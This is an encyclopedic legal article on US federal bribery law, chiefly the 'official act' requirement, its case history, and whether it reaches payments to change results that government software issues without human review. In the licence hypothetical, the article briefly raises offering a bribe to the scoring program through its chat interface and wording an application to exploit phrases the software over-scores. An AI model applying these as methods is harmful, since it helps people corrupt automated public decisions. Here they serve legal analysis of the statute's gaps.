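# Bribery of automated government decisions and the "official act" requirement in United States federal law

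## What federal bribery law punishes and how agencies automate decisions

Section 201 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to bribe a federal official, and it applies both to the person who pays and to the official who takes the payment. Its central offence concerns money meant to influence an "official act", roughly a decision or action on a matter before a public official. When Congress enacted the present section in 1962, an official or a member of the official's staff usually read the file and decided. Agencies now use software to grant benefits, issue licences and score bids, and some of these systems put the result into effect without any official looking at the case. When somebody pays to change such a result, it is hard to say whose decision the money was meant to influence, or whether there was an official act at all. The exact words of the statute matter a good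 deal here because it is a criminal law.

### Who can give a bribe and who can take one

The main offence in section 201 of the U.S. Code, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, opens with the word "whoever", so anyone can commit it by giving a bribe. It covers a person who "gives, offers or promises" something, which means an offer is enough. If an applicant offers a clerk a bribe and the clerk refuses it, only the applicant has committed bribery. Similarly, an official who demands a bribe commits the offence even if nobody pays it.

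A bribe can be "anything of value". *Particular Elements*, a page from an archived Justice Department manual for federal prosecutors, says this includes intangible benefits and that value depends on what the thing was worth to the defendant, not on its market price. A promise to the official to pay someone else, such as a relative or a favourite charity, also counts, and the words "directly or indirectly" cover payments through a go-between.

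The offence requires the recipient to be a "public official". The definition covers members of Congress, jurors, and any "officer or employee" of the United States or of a department, agency or branch of its government, which for this purpose includes the District of Columbia. Rank is irrelevant, and the prosecutors' manual refers to "any garden-variety Federal employee". The definition also covers non-employees, since it includes any "person acting for or on behalf of the United States" if they act "in any official function" and "under or by authority of" a federal body.

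In *Dixson v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied those last phrases, which are the ones that matter for contractors, to officers of a private social-service corporation in Peoria. The city had picked the corporation to administer its federal housing grants, and the officers had extracted kickbacks from building contractors. They had no agreement with the federal government, but the Court held that they were public officials because the test is whether a person holds "a position of public trust with official federal responsibilities". The Court also held that working for an organisation that receives federal money is not enough to make someone a public official. The person must have some responsibility for carrying out a federal programme or policy.

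Section 201 does not cover foreign officials. Congress added an offence of demanding bribes as a foreign official to it in December 2023, but seven months later the *Foreign Extortion Prevention Technical Corrections Act* (2024) moved that offence to a new section 1352. The new section covers a foreign official who takes a bribe in return for "conferring any improper advantage" in connection with business, and it does not require anything like an official act. The words "improper advantage" do not appear in section 201.

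### "Corruptly" and the exchange

A payment to a public official is a bribe only if the payer or the official acts "corruptly", which the Justice Department manual defines as acting "with a bad or evil purpose". There must also be a quid pro quo ("something for something"). Justice Antonin Scalia (1999), writing for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California*, described this requirement as a specific intent to trade something of value for an official act. The manual compares it to a contract in which one side buys, or means to buy, and the other sells. Prosecutors seldom find a written agreement, but they can prove one from a pattern of payments and favours between the same two people.

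In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an official act but made clear that agreeing to perform one is enough for bribery, even if the official never does it. *How DC Circ. Ruling Permits Playacting Bribery Defense* (Liz Aloi, 2026) discusses *United States v. Burke*, a recent decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. On Aloi's account, the ruling may let officials escape conviction by claiming that they never intended to keep the corrupt agreement, which appears to conflict with rulings of other appeals courts, and Congress may have to close the gap. The defense could also matter for automated systems, since an employee might take money to "fix" a result that only the software controls, knowing that they cannot change it.

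### The three bribery offences

Section 201(b) contains three offences of bribing a public official, which differ in what the payment is meant to obtain. Each offence has one version for the payer and another for the official.

Official-act bribery, in paragraphs (1)(A) and (2)(A), is the offence most people think of as bribery. An official act is a "decision or action" on a lawsuit, a permit application or some other question or dispute. A public official must have the matter pending, or it must be one that "may by law be brought" to an official. The official's connection with it must come from an "official capacity" or a "place of trust or profit", an old expression for public office. Under *McDonnell*, the matter must also be specific and focused, and arranging a meeting about it is not, by itself, a decision or action on it.

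This definition does not specify who makes the decision. An official appears in it only as the person before whom the matter is or could be pending. The surrounding provisions differ in how clearly they identify the decision-maker. The official commits the offence by taking a bribe in return for being influenced "in the performance of" an official act, which suggests that the official performs it. The payer needs only an intent "to influence any official act", and those words do not specify whose. The difference rarely matters when a person makes the decision, but it may matter a great deal when software produces the result.

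Fraud bribery, in paragraphs (1)(B) and (2)(B), does not mention official acts. The payment must be meant to get the official to commit, help with, or "allow" a fraud on the United States, or to "make opportunity" for one. The official need not decide anything. A warehouse clerk who takes money to look away while a supplier bills the government for goods that never arrived has allowed a fraud, even though no application or proceeding was before the clerk.

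Official-duty bribery, in paragraphs (1)(C) and (2)(C), covers payments to make an official "do or omit to do any act" in breach of duty. Because the text says "act" rather than "official act", the definition of "official act", which refers to pending questions and controversies, does not apply. A prosecutor must instead identify a duty and show that the payment was for breaking it. A guard who takes $500 to leave a gate unlocked easily fits this offence. An official who sells a ruling might also fit, if the sale breaks a duty. A single payment can fall under two or all three of these offences.

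*Public Corruption* (Lewis, 2023), a survey in the *American Criminal Law Review*, leaves aside fraud bribery and official-duty bribery because prosecutors bring them less often. If an official had no authority at all over a matter and did something unauthorised and illegal in return for money, there may be no official act, as a federal appeals court held in 1948. The Justice Department manual suggests that prosecutors could charge such a case as fraud bribery or official-duty bribery instead. The advice is old and does not concern software, but many people who look after automated systems can likewise make a result happen without having the legal power to decide it.

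### Gratuities and penalties

Section 201(c) creates a lesser offence, the gratuity, which is a payment "for or because of" an official act without the corrupt exchange that bribery requires. The prosecutors' manual warns that a gratuity can come before the act, like a tip in advance, although it also repeats the saying that a bribe says "please" and a gratuity says "thank you". In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court looked to when the payment was agreed, not when it was made. A payment agreed before the decision is a bribe, even if the official receives it afterwards. If nobody mentioned a reward until after the official had decided, the payment is at most a gratuity.

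Bribes can be hard to distinguish from gratuities. In an example from the Justice Department manual, a company with a pending bid takes the contracting officer, whom it hardly knows, on an all-expenses-paid cruise a week before the award. Without direct evidence of a deal, whether the cruise is a bribe or a gratuity depends on circumstances such as whether the company won, how well qualified it was, how much say the officer had, and what the cruise cost. According to the manual, prosecutors without strong evidence on such points would probably end up charging a gratuity.

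*Sun-Diamond* held that even a gratuity must be linked to a particular official act. A trade association of fruit and nut growers had given the Secretary of Agriculture, Mike Espy, about $5,900 in presents, including tennis tickets and luggage. The association had business before his department, but the indictment did not connect any gift to a specific matter. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if the association gave the presents simply because Espy held office. Scalia rejected that reading, pointing out that it would make it a crime for a school principal to give the visiting Secretary of Education a baseball cap. The decision also superseded a passage in the prosecutors' manual that had treated payments to keep an official "happy" as enough on the most liberal view of the statute.

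Bribes and gratuities differ in two further ways. According to the Justice Department's *Bribery Of Public Officials*, from the same manual, a bribe may go to anyone, while a gratuity has to benefit the official personally. The gratuity offence also covers only official acts, so section 201 has no lesser version of fraud bribery or official-duty bribery. If a court held that a result produced by software was not an official act, a bribe to change it might still fall under one of the other two bribery offences, but a thank-you payment made afterwards, with no prior agreement, would fall outside the section.

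Bribery carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual or $500,000 for an organisation, or three times the value of the bribe if that is more. The court may also bar the offender from federal office. A gratuity carries up to two years in prison and a fine with the same dollar limits. State and local officials mostly come under a different statute, section 666, which deals with governments and organisations that receive federal money. It carries up to ten years for bribery and, as the Supreme Court held in *Snyder*, does not cover gratuities. The defendant in that case was an Indiana mayor who had received $13,000 from a truck dealer after his city bought about $1.1 million worth of trash trucks from it.

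### Three ways to automate a decision

The phrase "automated decision" covers arrangements that the bribery statute may treat quite differently. Here it means only a grant, refusal or ranking that takes effect as the software produced it, without an official considering the individual case first. A decision still counts as automated if officials designed the rules, study the totals every month or have the power to step in.

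With human sign-off, the software recommends a decision, and an official must approve it before it takes effect. The official might reread the file and sometimes disagree, or might approve hundreds of recommendations in an afternoon and never have rejected one. Either way, a person acts on the individual matter, and somebody could bribe that person to act differently. One system can combine human sign-off with automated decisions. For example, an agency might let its software grant the easy applications but send every proposed refusal to a member of staff, in which case the grants are automated decisions and the refusals are not.

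Many agencies contract with a private company, the vendor, to build and run such software. A vendor's system may issue final results or only recommend them. In either case, the people who understand the scoring best, and who can alter it with the least chance of being noticed, may not work for the government.

A typical automated system involves three people. The responsible official is the officer whom a statute or delegation names as the decision-maker, even if someone or something else does the work. This official may never see a case. The operator is an agency employee who configures the system, feeds it data, monitors it or can override it. An operator can often change a result in seconds but may have no legal authority to decide anything. The vendor engineer writes or adjusts the software from outside the agency. In a paper-based office, the legal power to decide and the practical power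 to produce the result usually lay with one person or with people in the same chain of command. Automation can separate these powers, and a rational briber will approach whoever has the practical power.

### The licence example

In a hypothetical case, a federal statute provides that the Administrator of an agency "shall determine" applications for a certain licence. The Administrator has assigned this work to software that a vendor built and agency operators maintain. The software scores each application from 0 to 100, issues the licence if the score is 70 or above, and refuses it otherwise. No human reviews the application in either case. One applicant scores 62.

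If the agency had kept human sign-off, the applicant's obvious choice would be to bribe the official who approves the results, which would be a familiar kind of bribery case. Without sign-off, the applicant has five ways to get a licence.

1. The software has a chat interface, and the applicant uses it to offer the software money for a passing score. Section 201 requires an offer to a public official, direct or indirect. Can a program be one, and if it cannot, has the applicant made an offer to anybody?

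2. The applicant pays an operator to override this one record. The operator is a federal employee and the payment concerns a single application, so much of the statute seems to fit. But the law gives the determination to the Administrator, and in practice the software makes it. Is the override a "decision or action" on a pending matter, or is it interference with a decision that belongs to someone else?

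3. The applicant pays an operator to lower the threshold from 70 to 60 for everyone. Nobody touches the applicant's record. The licence issues all the same, and so do licences for strangers who scored between 60 and 69 and paid nothing. Is a general setting specific enough to be the subject of an official act? If it is not, can the prosecution point to the applicant's own licence, which the software granted under the new setting?

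4. The applicant pays a vendor engineer to change the weights, the numbers that fix how much each fact in an application adds to the score. The engineer works for a private company and may never have met the Administrator. Is the engineer a "person acting for or on behalf of the United States", and does any other bribery statute apply if not?

5. The applicant pays nobody, and instead writes the application so as to mislead the software, perhaps with phrases that it is known to score too generously. There is no bribe here and no one to receive it. Which federal crimes, if any, cover a deception when no official read the application and so no official believed it?

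## How courts read the bribery statute broadly, 1853 to 1984

Long before agencies used software, federal courts heard bribery cases about people who could bring about an official result but had no legal power to decide it. Some advised the person who decided, some checked the figures, and some worked for private companies. For more than a century, the courts nearly always held that the bribery statute covered them. They applied several versions of the statute, and the differences in wording matter for automated decisions.

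### From one offence to three

Congress passed the first general federal bribery law in 1853, as part of an "Act to Prevent Frauds upon the Treasury". As the Supreme Court recounted in *Dixson*, Congress was mainly worried about fraudulent claims for government money but wrote a much wider provision. The act covered bribes to members of Congress, officers of the United States and anyone "discharging any official function under, or in connection with, any department". In the 1870s, revisers replaced some of these words with "person acting for or on behalf of the United States", which they meant as a change of style. The phrase is still in section 201.

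The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Paitsel* (2025), which upheld the conviction of an FBI agent who had sold information from a database, traces the later changes to the statute. By 1901 the law also covered payments to make an official break a "lawful duty". The criminal code of 1909 put the payer's offence in section 39 and the official's in section 117. Section 117 applied to an official who took money intending it to influence "his decision or action" on a matter. Section 39 used similar words for the payer but also covered payments meant to bring about a fraud on the United States or a breach of duty.

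In 1948 Congress extended the law to people acting for government-owned corporations, largely in response to an earlier Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Strang*. It reorganised the law more thoroughly in 1962, dividing bribery into the three offences that section 201 now contains. A lawyer told the Supreme Court during the argument in *Dixson* that the 1962 reorganisation had combined 13 statutes into one.

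Committees of both houses reported that the 1962 act made "no significant changes of substance". The D.C. Circuit nevertheless reads the act as making official-act bribery narrower than the single offence it replaced. Both can be right if the three present offences together cover what the old law covered, while each covers less by itself. This makes the older cases harder to use, because a decision from before 1962 may show that some conduct was bribery without showing which of the three offences it would now fall under.

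### Birdsall and the customs of a department

The leading case on the 1909 code is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Birdsall* (1914). Birdsall, an Iowa lawyer, wanted reduced sentences for clients who had pleaded guilty to selling liquor to Native Americans, then a federal crime. The judge said he would not change the sentences unless the Commissioner of Indian Affairs recommended it, and the local federal prosecutor said he would not support a request for presidential clemency without the Commissioner's recommendation. The Commissioner relied on special officers in the field for advice on such cases. According to the indictments, Birdsall paid two of these officers, Brents and Van Wert, to tell the Commissioner falsely that the facts they knew favoured leniency.

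Neither officer could shorten a sentence. They advised the Commissioner, who advised the judge or the prosecutor, and a request for clemency then had to go through the Attorney General to the President. The trial court dismissed the charges because no act of Congress gave the Interior Department, which included the Commissioner's office, any duty to advise on clemency. Birdsall's lawyers argued that an officer who gave such advice acted as a private individual.

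The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the bribery provisions covered "every action that is within the range of official duty", and that "an established usage which constituted the common law of the department" could create such a duty without a statute or written rule. The government had warned that limiting the law to written duties would leave much official work unprotected, since anyone could safely pay an official to do an unwritten part of the job corruptly. Hughes agreed that settled practice often fixes duties that written rules do not fully define.

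A department can create duties by custom only within its legal authority. Hughes therefore spent much of the opinion showing that Congress had put the Commissioner in charge of Indian affairs generally and had funded a force to suppress the liquor trade. The case reached the Court before any trial, so the justices assumed that the practice described in the indictments existed, though prosecutors would still have had to prove it.

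If an agency's operators have corrected scores by hand for years with their superiors' approval, *Birdsall* suggests that correcting scores is part of their official work even if no manual mentions it. A job description that lists only "technical maintenance" would not be decisive.

### Acts beyond an official's legal power

Brents and Van Wert were doing work that their department expected of them. The case of Albert Fall, the Secretary of the Interior at the centre of the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, was different. Fall had taken $100,000 from the oil executive Edward Doheny and had arranged contracts and a lease on the navy's oil reserves in California for Doheny's company. President Harding had transferred control of the reserves from the Navy Department to Fall's department by an order that the courts later declared void. Fall argued that he had no legal power over the matter, and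 that nobody can bribe an official over a matter on which the law gives him no duty to act.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this defence in *Fall v. United States* (1931). The order was in force until a court struck it down, and Fall had acted as Secretary throughout. The court adopted a New York definition that requires only that the official have "some official relation" to the matter, even if the act is "technically beyond his official powers or duties". It made an exception for a "mere usurper in office" and for a private person who performs official acts without any appearance of authority.

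Most state courts took a similar view, according to the D.C. Circuit's survey in *Paitsel*. In 1945, for example, Washington's highest court upheld the conviction of a policeman who had released a prisoner in return for a diamond ring, and held that it did not matter whether he had any right to do so. Missouri's highest court had taken a stricter view in 1903, holding that bribery required the official to have a legal duty to act on the matter.

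The old case closest to an operator's position is a ruling on seized liquor, quoted in *Daniels v. United States*, a Prohibition-era decision. The official in that earlier case had no power to decide whether a seizure was legal, but he could tell the custodian that the owner's permits were good enough and have the liquor released. The court held that this was "decision and action sufficient" because it was "practically within his power, no matter if against the law". An operator who can override a licence score but has no authority to grant licences is in much the same position. However, the 1948 ruling cited in the prosecutors' manual supports the opposite view, so the point was open to dispute.

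Courts also applied the statute to officials who only gave advice. In *United States v. Heffler* (1968), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit repeated the standard rule that the statute applies if the employee's advice "would be influential", even if someone else makes the final decision.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carson* (1972) applied this idea to political influence. Robert Carson was the administrative assistant to Senator Hiram Fong, a member of the Judiciary Committee. Several men under investigation over stock deals wanted the Justice Department to drop the case or treat them leniently. Richard Kleindienst, then Deputy Attorney General, testified that Carson told him a friend in trouble would give $50,000 to $100,000 to President Nixon's re-election campaign. Kleindienst replied that he could do nothing. A month later, a go-between handed Carson $2,500 in the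 senator's office while an undercover FBI agent recorded the meeting. Nobody suggested that Fong knew about the scheme.

Carson argued that using personal influence on another branch of government was not an official act. The court disagreed, citing *Birdsall*, because senators' assistants regularly pressed agencies on behalf of constituents and settled practice had made this part of the job. It added that Carson's influence came mainly from his official position. The ruling carries less weight than its wording suggests, because Carson's lawyers had not properly objected to the jury instructions, so the court reviewed them only for plain error. *McDonnell* later limited which uses of influence count.

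### The Peoria housing grants

The officials in these cases worked for the government, but Dixson and Hinton, the defendants in *Dixson*, worked for the private corporation that ran Peoria's federal housing grants.

In 1979 the Department of Housing and Urban Development gave the city of Peoria, Illinois, two block grants for urban renewal, of $400,000 and $638,000. The recipient of a block grant spends the money itself, under federal rules. Peoria passed the work to a non-profit, United Neighborhoods, Inc., which hired Dixson as its executive director and Hinton to coordinate housing repairs. According to the evidence at trial, the two men took $42,694 in kickbacks from building contractors. One contractor testified that on each job he received a first cheque for 20 percent of the contract price and handed over half of it in cash. Dixson and Hinton were each sentenced to seven and a half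 years in prison.

A housing committee was formally required to approve the contractors' bids, but it had approved only one of the ten contracts that went to one contractor, and Hinton had signed the other nine. The Supreme Court accepted that the committee's review was a "mere formality" and treated Dixson and Hinton as the people who chose who would benefit. The Court was deciding whether they were public officials, not what counts as an official act, but the same approach could matter when an official signs off on an automated decision without looking at the file.

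Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for five justices, admitted that the words "acting for or on behalf of the United States" could support either side, so he turned to the statute's history. Early drafts of the 1962 act had covered only an "officer, agent, or employee" of the United States. The Justice Department objected, and Congress kept the older, looser phrase. Marshall reasoned that Congress would not have needed the older phrase if it had wanted to cover only people with a formal tie to the government.

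Marshall also relied on *United States v. Levine*, a 1942 decision that a House committee had cited with approval. Levine checked milk dealers' claims for payment under a federal programme to stabilise prices, and he asked one dealer for a bribe to prevent investigations. He was not a federal employee, and his salary came from a levy on the milk trade. But nobody rechecked the claims after him, so his work led to payments from the Treasury. Marshall wrote that Levine "simply compiled data" that went to the Department of Agriculture. A person can therefore be a public official because of the information they supply, even if they don't approve payments.

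Marshall drew the "public trust" test from this history. Dixson and Hinton met the test because they handed out federal money under federal rules about where and how to spend it.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, joined by Justices Brennan, Rehnquist and Stevens. She relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. She thought the statute's history did not resolve the doubt, because Congress had apparently never considered people who work for grant recipients. Federal grants to state and local governments had grown from about $7 billion a year in 1962 to about $90 billion, yet she knew of no reported prosecution of a grant recipient's employee before the early 1970s. She also argued that someone who spends a grant does not normally act for the government that gave it. A scientist with a federal research grant, for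 example, is not acting for the United States. Federalism gave her another reason for caution, since the majority's reading could turn city and state staff into federal officials without their governments' consent.

O'Connor's last objection was that the new test was no clearer than the statute about who was covered. This is a fair criticism, because Marshall's minimum, "some degree of official responsibility", is hard to measure in advance. But the Court was less divided about federal contractors than the 5 to 4 vote suggests. O'Connor distinguished the earlier contractor cases because the people in them had "a more or less direct agency relationship with the Federal Government". A company that runs software under a contract with a federal agency is closer to those cases than to the Peoria grants, although its engineers would still need official responsibilities of their own to be covered.

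### Private employees doing federal work

One of the cases O'Connor distinguished was the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Kirby* (1978). Two men who sold grain to the Central Soya Company paid two inspectors to certify it as better than it was. The inspectors worked for Central Soya, which was overpaying for the grain, but the Department of Agriculture had licensed them, and federal rules required a licensed inspector to examine, grade and weigh all grain entering the warehouse. The court held that the inspectors were public officials because they acted on the Department's behalf when they issued their certificates.

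In *United States v. Hollingshead* (1982), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a building service manager at a Federal Reserve Bank who had taken kickbacks from contractors in connection with purchases. In *United States v. Griffin*, a private company's employee collected bids for housing repairs under a contract with the federal housing department. Although his job did not involve making policy, he too counted as a public official.

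After *Dixson*, a contract with a federal agency made it fairly easy to treat someone as a "public official" under the statute. In *United States v. Ricketts* (S.D.N.Y. 1987), prosecutors accused a manager at a privately run halfway house for federal prisoners of agreeing to take a bribe to "fix" a resident's failed urine test, which could have sent the resident back to prison. The judge refused to dismiss the charge. He said he did not need to go nearly as far as *Dixson*, because the halfway house had a contract with the Bureau of Prisons and the manager's work was much like a prison guard's. The Justice Department's brief in *Naccarato v. United States* (1991) lists similar rulings on a county jailer who supervised federal prisoners and a private property appraiser approved by the Veterans Administration.

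By then, courts had settled that working for a private employer is not in itself a defence. But the law still did not reach everyone who performs "any service for the government, however humble", as the Supreme Court had held in 1921 in a passage that the Second Circuit quoted in *Carson*.

### A person who decides

In all these cases, the money was meant to influence something a person would decide or certify. The judge in Iowa would have decided whether to shorten the sentences, and Dixson and Hinton chose the contractors. In *Kirby*, one inspector measured the grain's moisture with machines, but he filled in the certificate himself and admitted falsifying it. No defendant argued that a human decision was missing, so no court had to rule on whether the statute requires one.

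The judges' language shows that they assumed a human decision-maker. In *United States v. Heffler*, the Third Circuit described the harm of bribery as replacing "the judgment of a public official" with "the will of an interested person". When software refuses a licence, no official has exercised judgment on that application. A bribed operator still substitutes the applicant's wishes for the agency's rules, which is arguably the same harm, but the court did not describe it that way.

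The 1909 code referred to the official's own decision ("his decision or action"), but the present definition, which dates from 1962, does not specify whose decision it must be. Prosecutors can point out that, read literally, it covers a decision that no official made, as long as the matter could have come before one.

The defence can reply that Congress said it was making no significant change. It can also cite the Senate committee's explanation that an official act was defined to "include any decision or action taken by a public official". *Application of the Federal Bribery Statute to Civilian Aides* (1989), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, reproduces that explanation. The wording supports the defence, although "include" does not rule out decisions reached in some other way.

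## Clerks and police officers who sold the use of government computers, 1998 to 2007

By the 1990s, a clerk with an office computer could forge a convincing government decision without involving the person who was supposed to make it. In *United States v. Parker* (1998), the Fifth Circuit held that a Social Security clerk who forged such decisions for money had performed official acts. Nine years later, another federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a police detective who had taken money to look people up in a database. Unlike the clerk's forgeries, the detective's searches did not change what the government did.

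### The forged approvals

Joann Parker worked for the Social Security Administration as clerk to an administrative law judge, John Aronson. He heard appeals from people the agency had twice refused Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for elderly, blind or disabled people in need. Aronson reviewed each file, held a hearing if necessary, and wrote a decision granting or refusing the benefit. Parker helped at the hearings, took notes, and typed and mailed the decisions. She could use the office's computer network, but she had no authority to approve benefits or sign the judge's name.

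The scheme began at a hearing where Niknitta Simmons was appealing on behalf of her son Kevin. Aronson told her that he needed more documents before he could rule in her favour. Parker approached Simmons afterwards and offered to help. A few days later Parker gave her a letter approving the benefits, and later telephoned to demand money. Simmons refused, Kevin's benefits stopped, and Parker offered to have them restored for a payment. Simmons reported her. The FBI recorded their telephone calls and filmed Parker and her husband, Ralph, taking $500 at Simmons's home. After a further payment, Parker supplied a second letter, apparently signed by Aronson, that reinstated the benefits.

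Parker confessed to fraudulently approving benefits for five people. She had taken letters addressed to other applicants, changed the names and dates, and forged Aronson's signature. She said that two other agency employees had helped her. The fraudulent claims totaled $69,673.85, according to the report prepared for her sentencing. Parker argued that the loss should include only what she had collected from the applicants, since they were the only victims. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because the agency had paid out money it might not otherwise have paid.

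### Why the court called forgery an official act

The jury convicted Parker of conspiracy and five counts of official-duty bribery. On appeal she argued that the indictment was defective because she had no power to grant or deny benefits. In her view, the court should consider only acts within her authority, such as typing and mailing decisions.

The court treated acts in breach of duty as a kind of official act, so it turned to the statutory definition. It could have answered the question more briefly, because official-duty bribery does not require an official act, and a clerk who forges a judge's signature plainly breaks her duty.

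The definition of an official act includes matters pending before an official in that official's "place of trust or profit". Parker did not dispute that the applicants' appeals were pending in her office, and the court held that the definition covered them. It then relied on *Birdsall* and *Carson*, the cases about the field officers and the senator's assistant, to show that an official act can go beyond the official's formal authority. Parker's access to the network and the responsibility Aronson had given her allowed her to "cut and paste" parts of one document into another and make the result look real. The court concluded that using a government computer system to create fraudulent documents for pay is an official act, even if it falls outside the employee's formal authority. It also expected more cases of this kind "as access to government computer systems becomes more prevalent".

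The precedent that the court cited on "place of trust or profit" gives the court's decision limited support. In *United States v. Dobson* (1980), an Energy Department auditor had taken money from a refining company for a favourable memorandum about it, which he handed in after his resignation took effect. He argued that he was no longer an official by then, but the Fifth Circuit replied that he had been responsible for the memorandum, and had worked on it, while the department still employed him. Writing the memorandum was Dobson's own job, however, so the case offers little guidance on a clerk who does a judge's job.

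The court did not strictly need the phrase, because the definition covers matters pending before "any public official" and the appeals were pending before Aronson. It is less clear whether a forged letter is a "decision or action on" an appeal or only a false report that the judge had made a decision, and the court did not discuss this separately. Since the charge was official-duty bribery, Parker's conviction would probably have been sound either way, even if *McDonnell* undermines the court's reasoning.

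### A jersey, a cap and a lunch

A year later, the Supreme Court's *Sun-Diamond* decision pointed towards a narrower reading. The Court held that a gratuity must be linked to a particular official act, but it did not settle what an official act is. Scalia addressed that question through examples of trivial gifts, such as the school baseball cap and the replica jersey that a championship team gives the President at a White House ceremony. The government's lawyer had said at oral argument that farmers would commit a crime by giving the Secretary of Agriculture a free lunch when he came to speak to them, as long as he had matters affecting farmers before him. Scalia pointed out that the Secretary always has such matters before him.

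Scalia recognised that requiring a particular act might not protect the farmers, because a prosecutor could name the speech as the act. He answered that receiving a team, visiting a school and giving a speech are "assuredly 'official acts' in some sense" but do not meet the statutory definition. He quoted the definition but did not explain which words excluded these acts.

Scalia also urged caution because many other statutes and ethics rules already dealt with gifts to officials, often with precise exceptions. One rule, for example, let executive branch employees accept gifts worth $20 or less, up to $50 a year from one source. The government's reading of the gratuity offence had no such exception. He concluded that if a statute in this field could be read as "either a meat axe or a scalpel", courts should normally choose the scalpel.

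The Court did not need its remarks about jerseys and lunches to decide the case, and it did not mention *Birdsall*. Lower courts could therefore read the remarks as an exception only for trivial gifts, or as a sign that the definition excludes much of what officials do at work.

### The detective and the licence plates

The D.C. Circuit's judges divided over this in *Valdes v. United States* (2007). In February 2001 William Blake, an FBI informant posing as a judge, met Nelson Valdes, a District of Columbia police detective, at a Washington nightclub. A month later Blake asked Valdes to find the names and addresses behind some licence plates, saying that the owners owed him money. The owners were fictitious people whom the FBI had entered into state databases for the purpose. Valdes ran the plates through WALES, a restricted police database, and later checked whether a friend of Blake's had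 an outstanding arrest warrant. Blake gave him $450 over two weeks.

Valdes faced three counts of bribery, under both the official-act and the official-duty provisions. The trial judge refused to give the jury the statutory definition of an official act and told it that the term meant any decision or action "within the scope of the public official's authority". The jury acquitted him of bribery but convicted him of three counts of taking a gratuity, an offence that covers only official acts. Later descriptions of the case can obscure the charges and the verdict, as when the D.C. Circuit wrote in *Paitsel* that Valdes had faced a charge of official-act bribery.

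The full court reversed the conviction by seven votes to five. The government had argued that Valdes acted on two "questions", namely who owned a licence plate and whether a man was wanted. Judge Williams, writing for the majority, replied that "question" and "matter" take their meaning from nearby words such as "suit" and "proceeding". They refer to things the government decides, such as whether to prosecute someone or which firm should supply the Navy with submarines. The government does not normally decide what a person's name is. The Supreme Court later interpreted the two words similarly in *McDonnell*. Williams also read *Birdsall* narrowly, as holding that custom can bring an activity within the bribery law, but not that everything an official does on duty is an official act.

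Both sides agreed that a police investigation is a "matter", but Williams wrote that Valdes's searches were not part of one. A search would count as an official act only if it had some prospect of starting, stopping or redirecting a government investigation. Otherwise, a Justice Department lawyer who used the office's Westlaw account to look up a point of law for a friend would be performing one. In his view, giving out information was not normally an official act either. The main exception was a decision on a formal request, such as one under the Freedom of Information Act.

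Williams relied on the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Muntain* (1979). Muntain, a labour-relations official at the federal housing department, had used his union contacts, and sometimes his subordinates, to promote a private car-insurance scheme. The court threw out his gratuity convictions because no one at the department dealt officially with car insurance for unions. Williams read the case to mean that section 201 does not punish the misuse of government resources as such. But it can also be read more narrowly, since selling insurance was not part of Muntain's official work, whereas investigating people was Valdes's job.

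### Garland's dissent

Judge Merrick Garland read *Muntain* that way in a dissent that four other judges joined. He argued that running a search is an "action" and that an investigation is a "matter" even if it takes only a minute. When police stop a driver, one database search may be the whole investigation. If a superior had ordered Valdes to run the same searches, Garland wrote, nobody would have doubted that he was investigating. The majority had stressed that no officer had any reason to investigate these people. Garland answered that this is typical of bribery, in which an official takes money to do something he would otherwise have no reason to do.

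He also thought that the majority had misdescribed what Blake bought. Blake had learned what the government's files showed, which is different from learning where someone lives. A drug dealer, for instance, would prefer a courier whose name does not come up as wanted at a traffic stop. The government decides whether to reveal the contents of police files. This argument is stronger than the majority's contrast with "Where do you live?" suggests. The majority would have to reply that nobody had put that decision before any official, since Blake had privately asked a detective for the information and paid him cash.

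Garland agreed that the jury instruction was wrong, so he would have sent the case back for a new trial. In a separate dissent, Judge Karen Henderson went further in defence of the old law. She thought that *Birdsall* still bound the court and dismissed *Sun-Diamond* as a "spectacular red-herring".

Garland's main practical worry was that section 201 would no longer cover some rewards, such as cash that a detective received after giving a criminal a witness's address, with no earlier agreement. The majority accepted this as a balance Congress had chosen, in which the ban on bribery covers more kinds of act than the ban on rewards but requires a closer connection between payment and act.

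Williams wrote that prosecutors could still charge bribery when someone pays an official "to provide information in violation of official duty". His examples included a 1965 case about a scheme to pay an Air Force sergeant for the names of new recruits. Judge Brett Kavanaugh added in a concurrence that the evidence was sufficient to convict Valdes of bribery, but that the jury had "split the difference" between acquittal and that more serious charge. He expected juries in similar future cases to consider only bribery.

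Prosecutors have continued to bring such cases. *Employee Fraud* (SSA OIG, 2011), a notice from the Social Security Administration's inspector general, describes an employee who gave an outsider records from the agency's computer database and confirmed people's personal details. The outsider used the information to open bank accounts and credit cards, and paid her with cash, groceries, medical supplies and a car. The employee pleaded guilty to taking bribes in connection with her official duties and received four months in prison and four months of home confinement. In *United States v. Forrest* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the official-duty conviction of a police officer who had sold accident victims' contact details.

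### Producing a decision and retrieving information

Williams wrote that his interpretation "easily covers" *Parker*. The government answers the question of who should receive a disability benefit, and Parker answered it herself by forging letters. Valdes did not alter any record or cause any official decision. This difference explains why the majority could reverse his conviction and still approve of hers on the meaning of "official act".

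But it only partly explains why Parker lost her appeal and Valdes won his. Parker's jury had convicted her of official-duty bribery, which does not require an official act, while Valdes's jury had convicted him only of taking gratuities, which does require one. The majority's remarks in Valdes's case suggest that he would have lost if the jury had convicted him of official-duty bribery, even though he supplied only information.

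A gratuity charge against Parker would have tested the contrast better, and it would not have been far-fetched, since she asked Simmons for money only after delivering the first letter. The forgery would then have had to be an official act, and the authority for treating it as one is weaker than Williams's approval suggests. The Fifth Circuit had cited *United States v. Gjieli*, a 1983 Sixth Circuit decision, for the point that an employee's specific authority does not limit the offence. Yet Williams cited *Gjieli* as holding that official-act bribery, unlike official-duty bribery, requires the act to fall within the employee's official function. On that reading, Parker's forgery might not qualify, because her function was to type decisions rather than make them.

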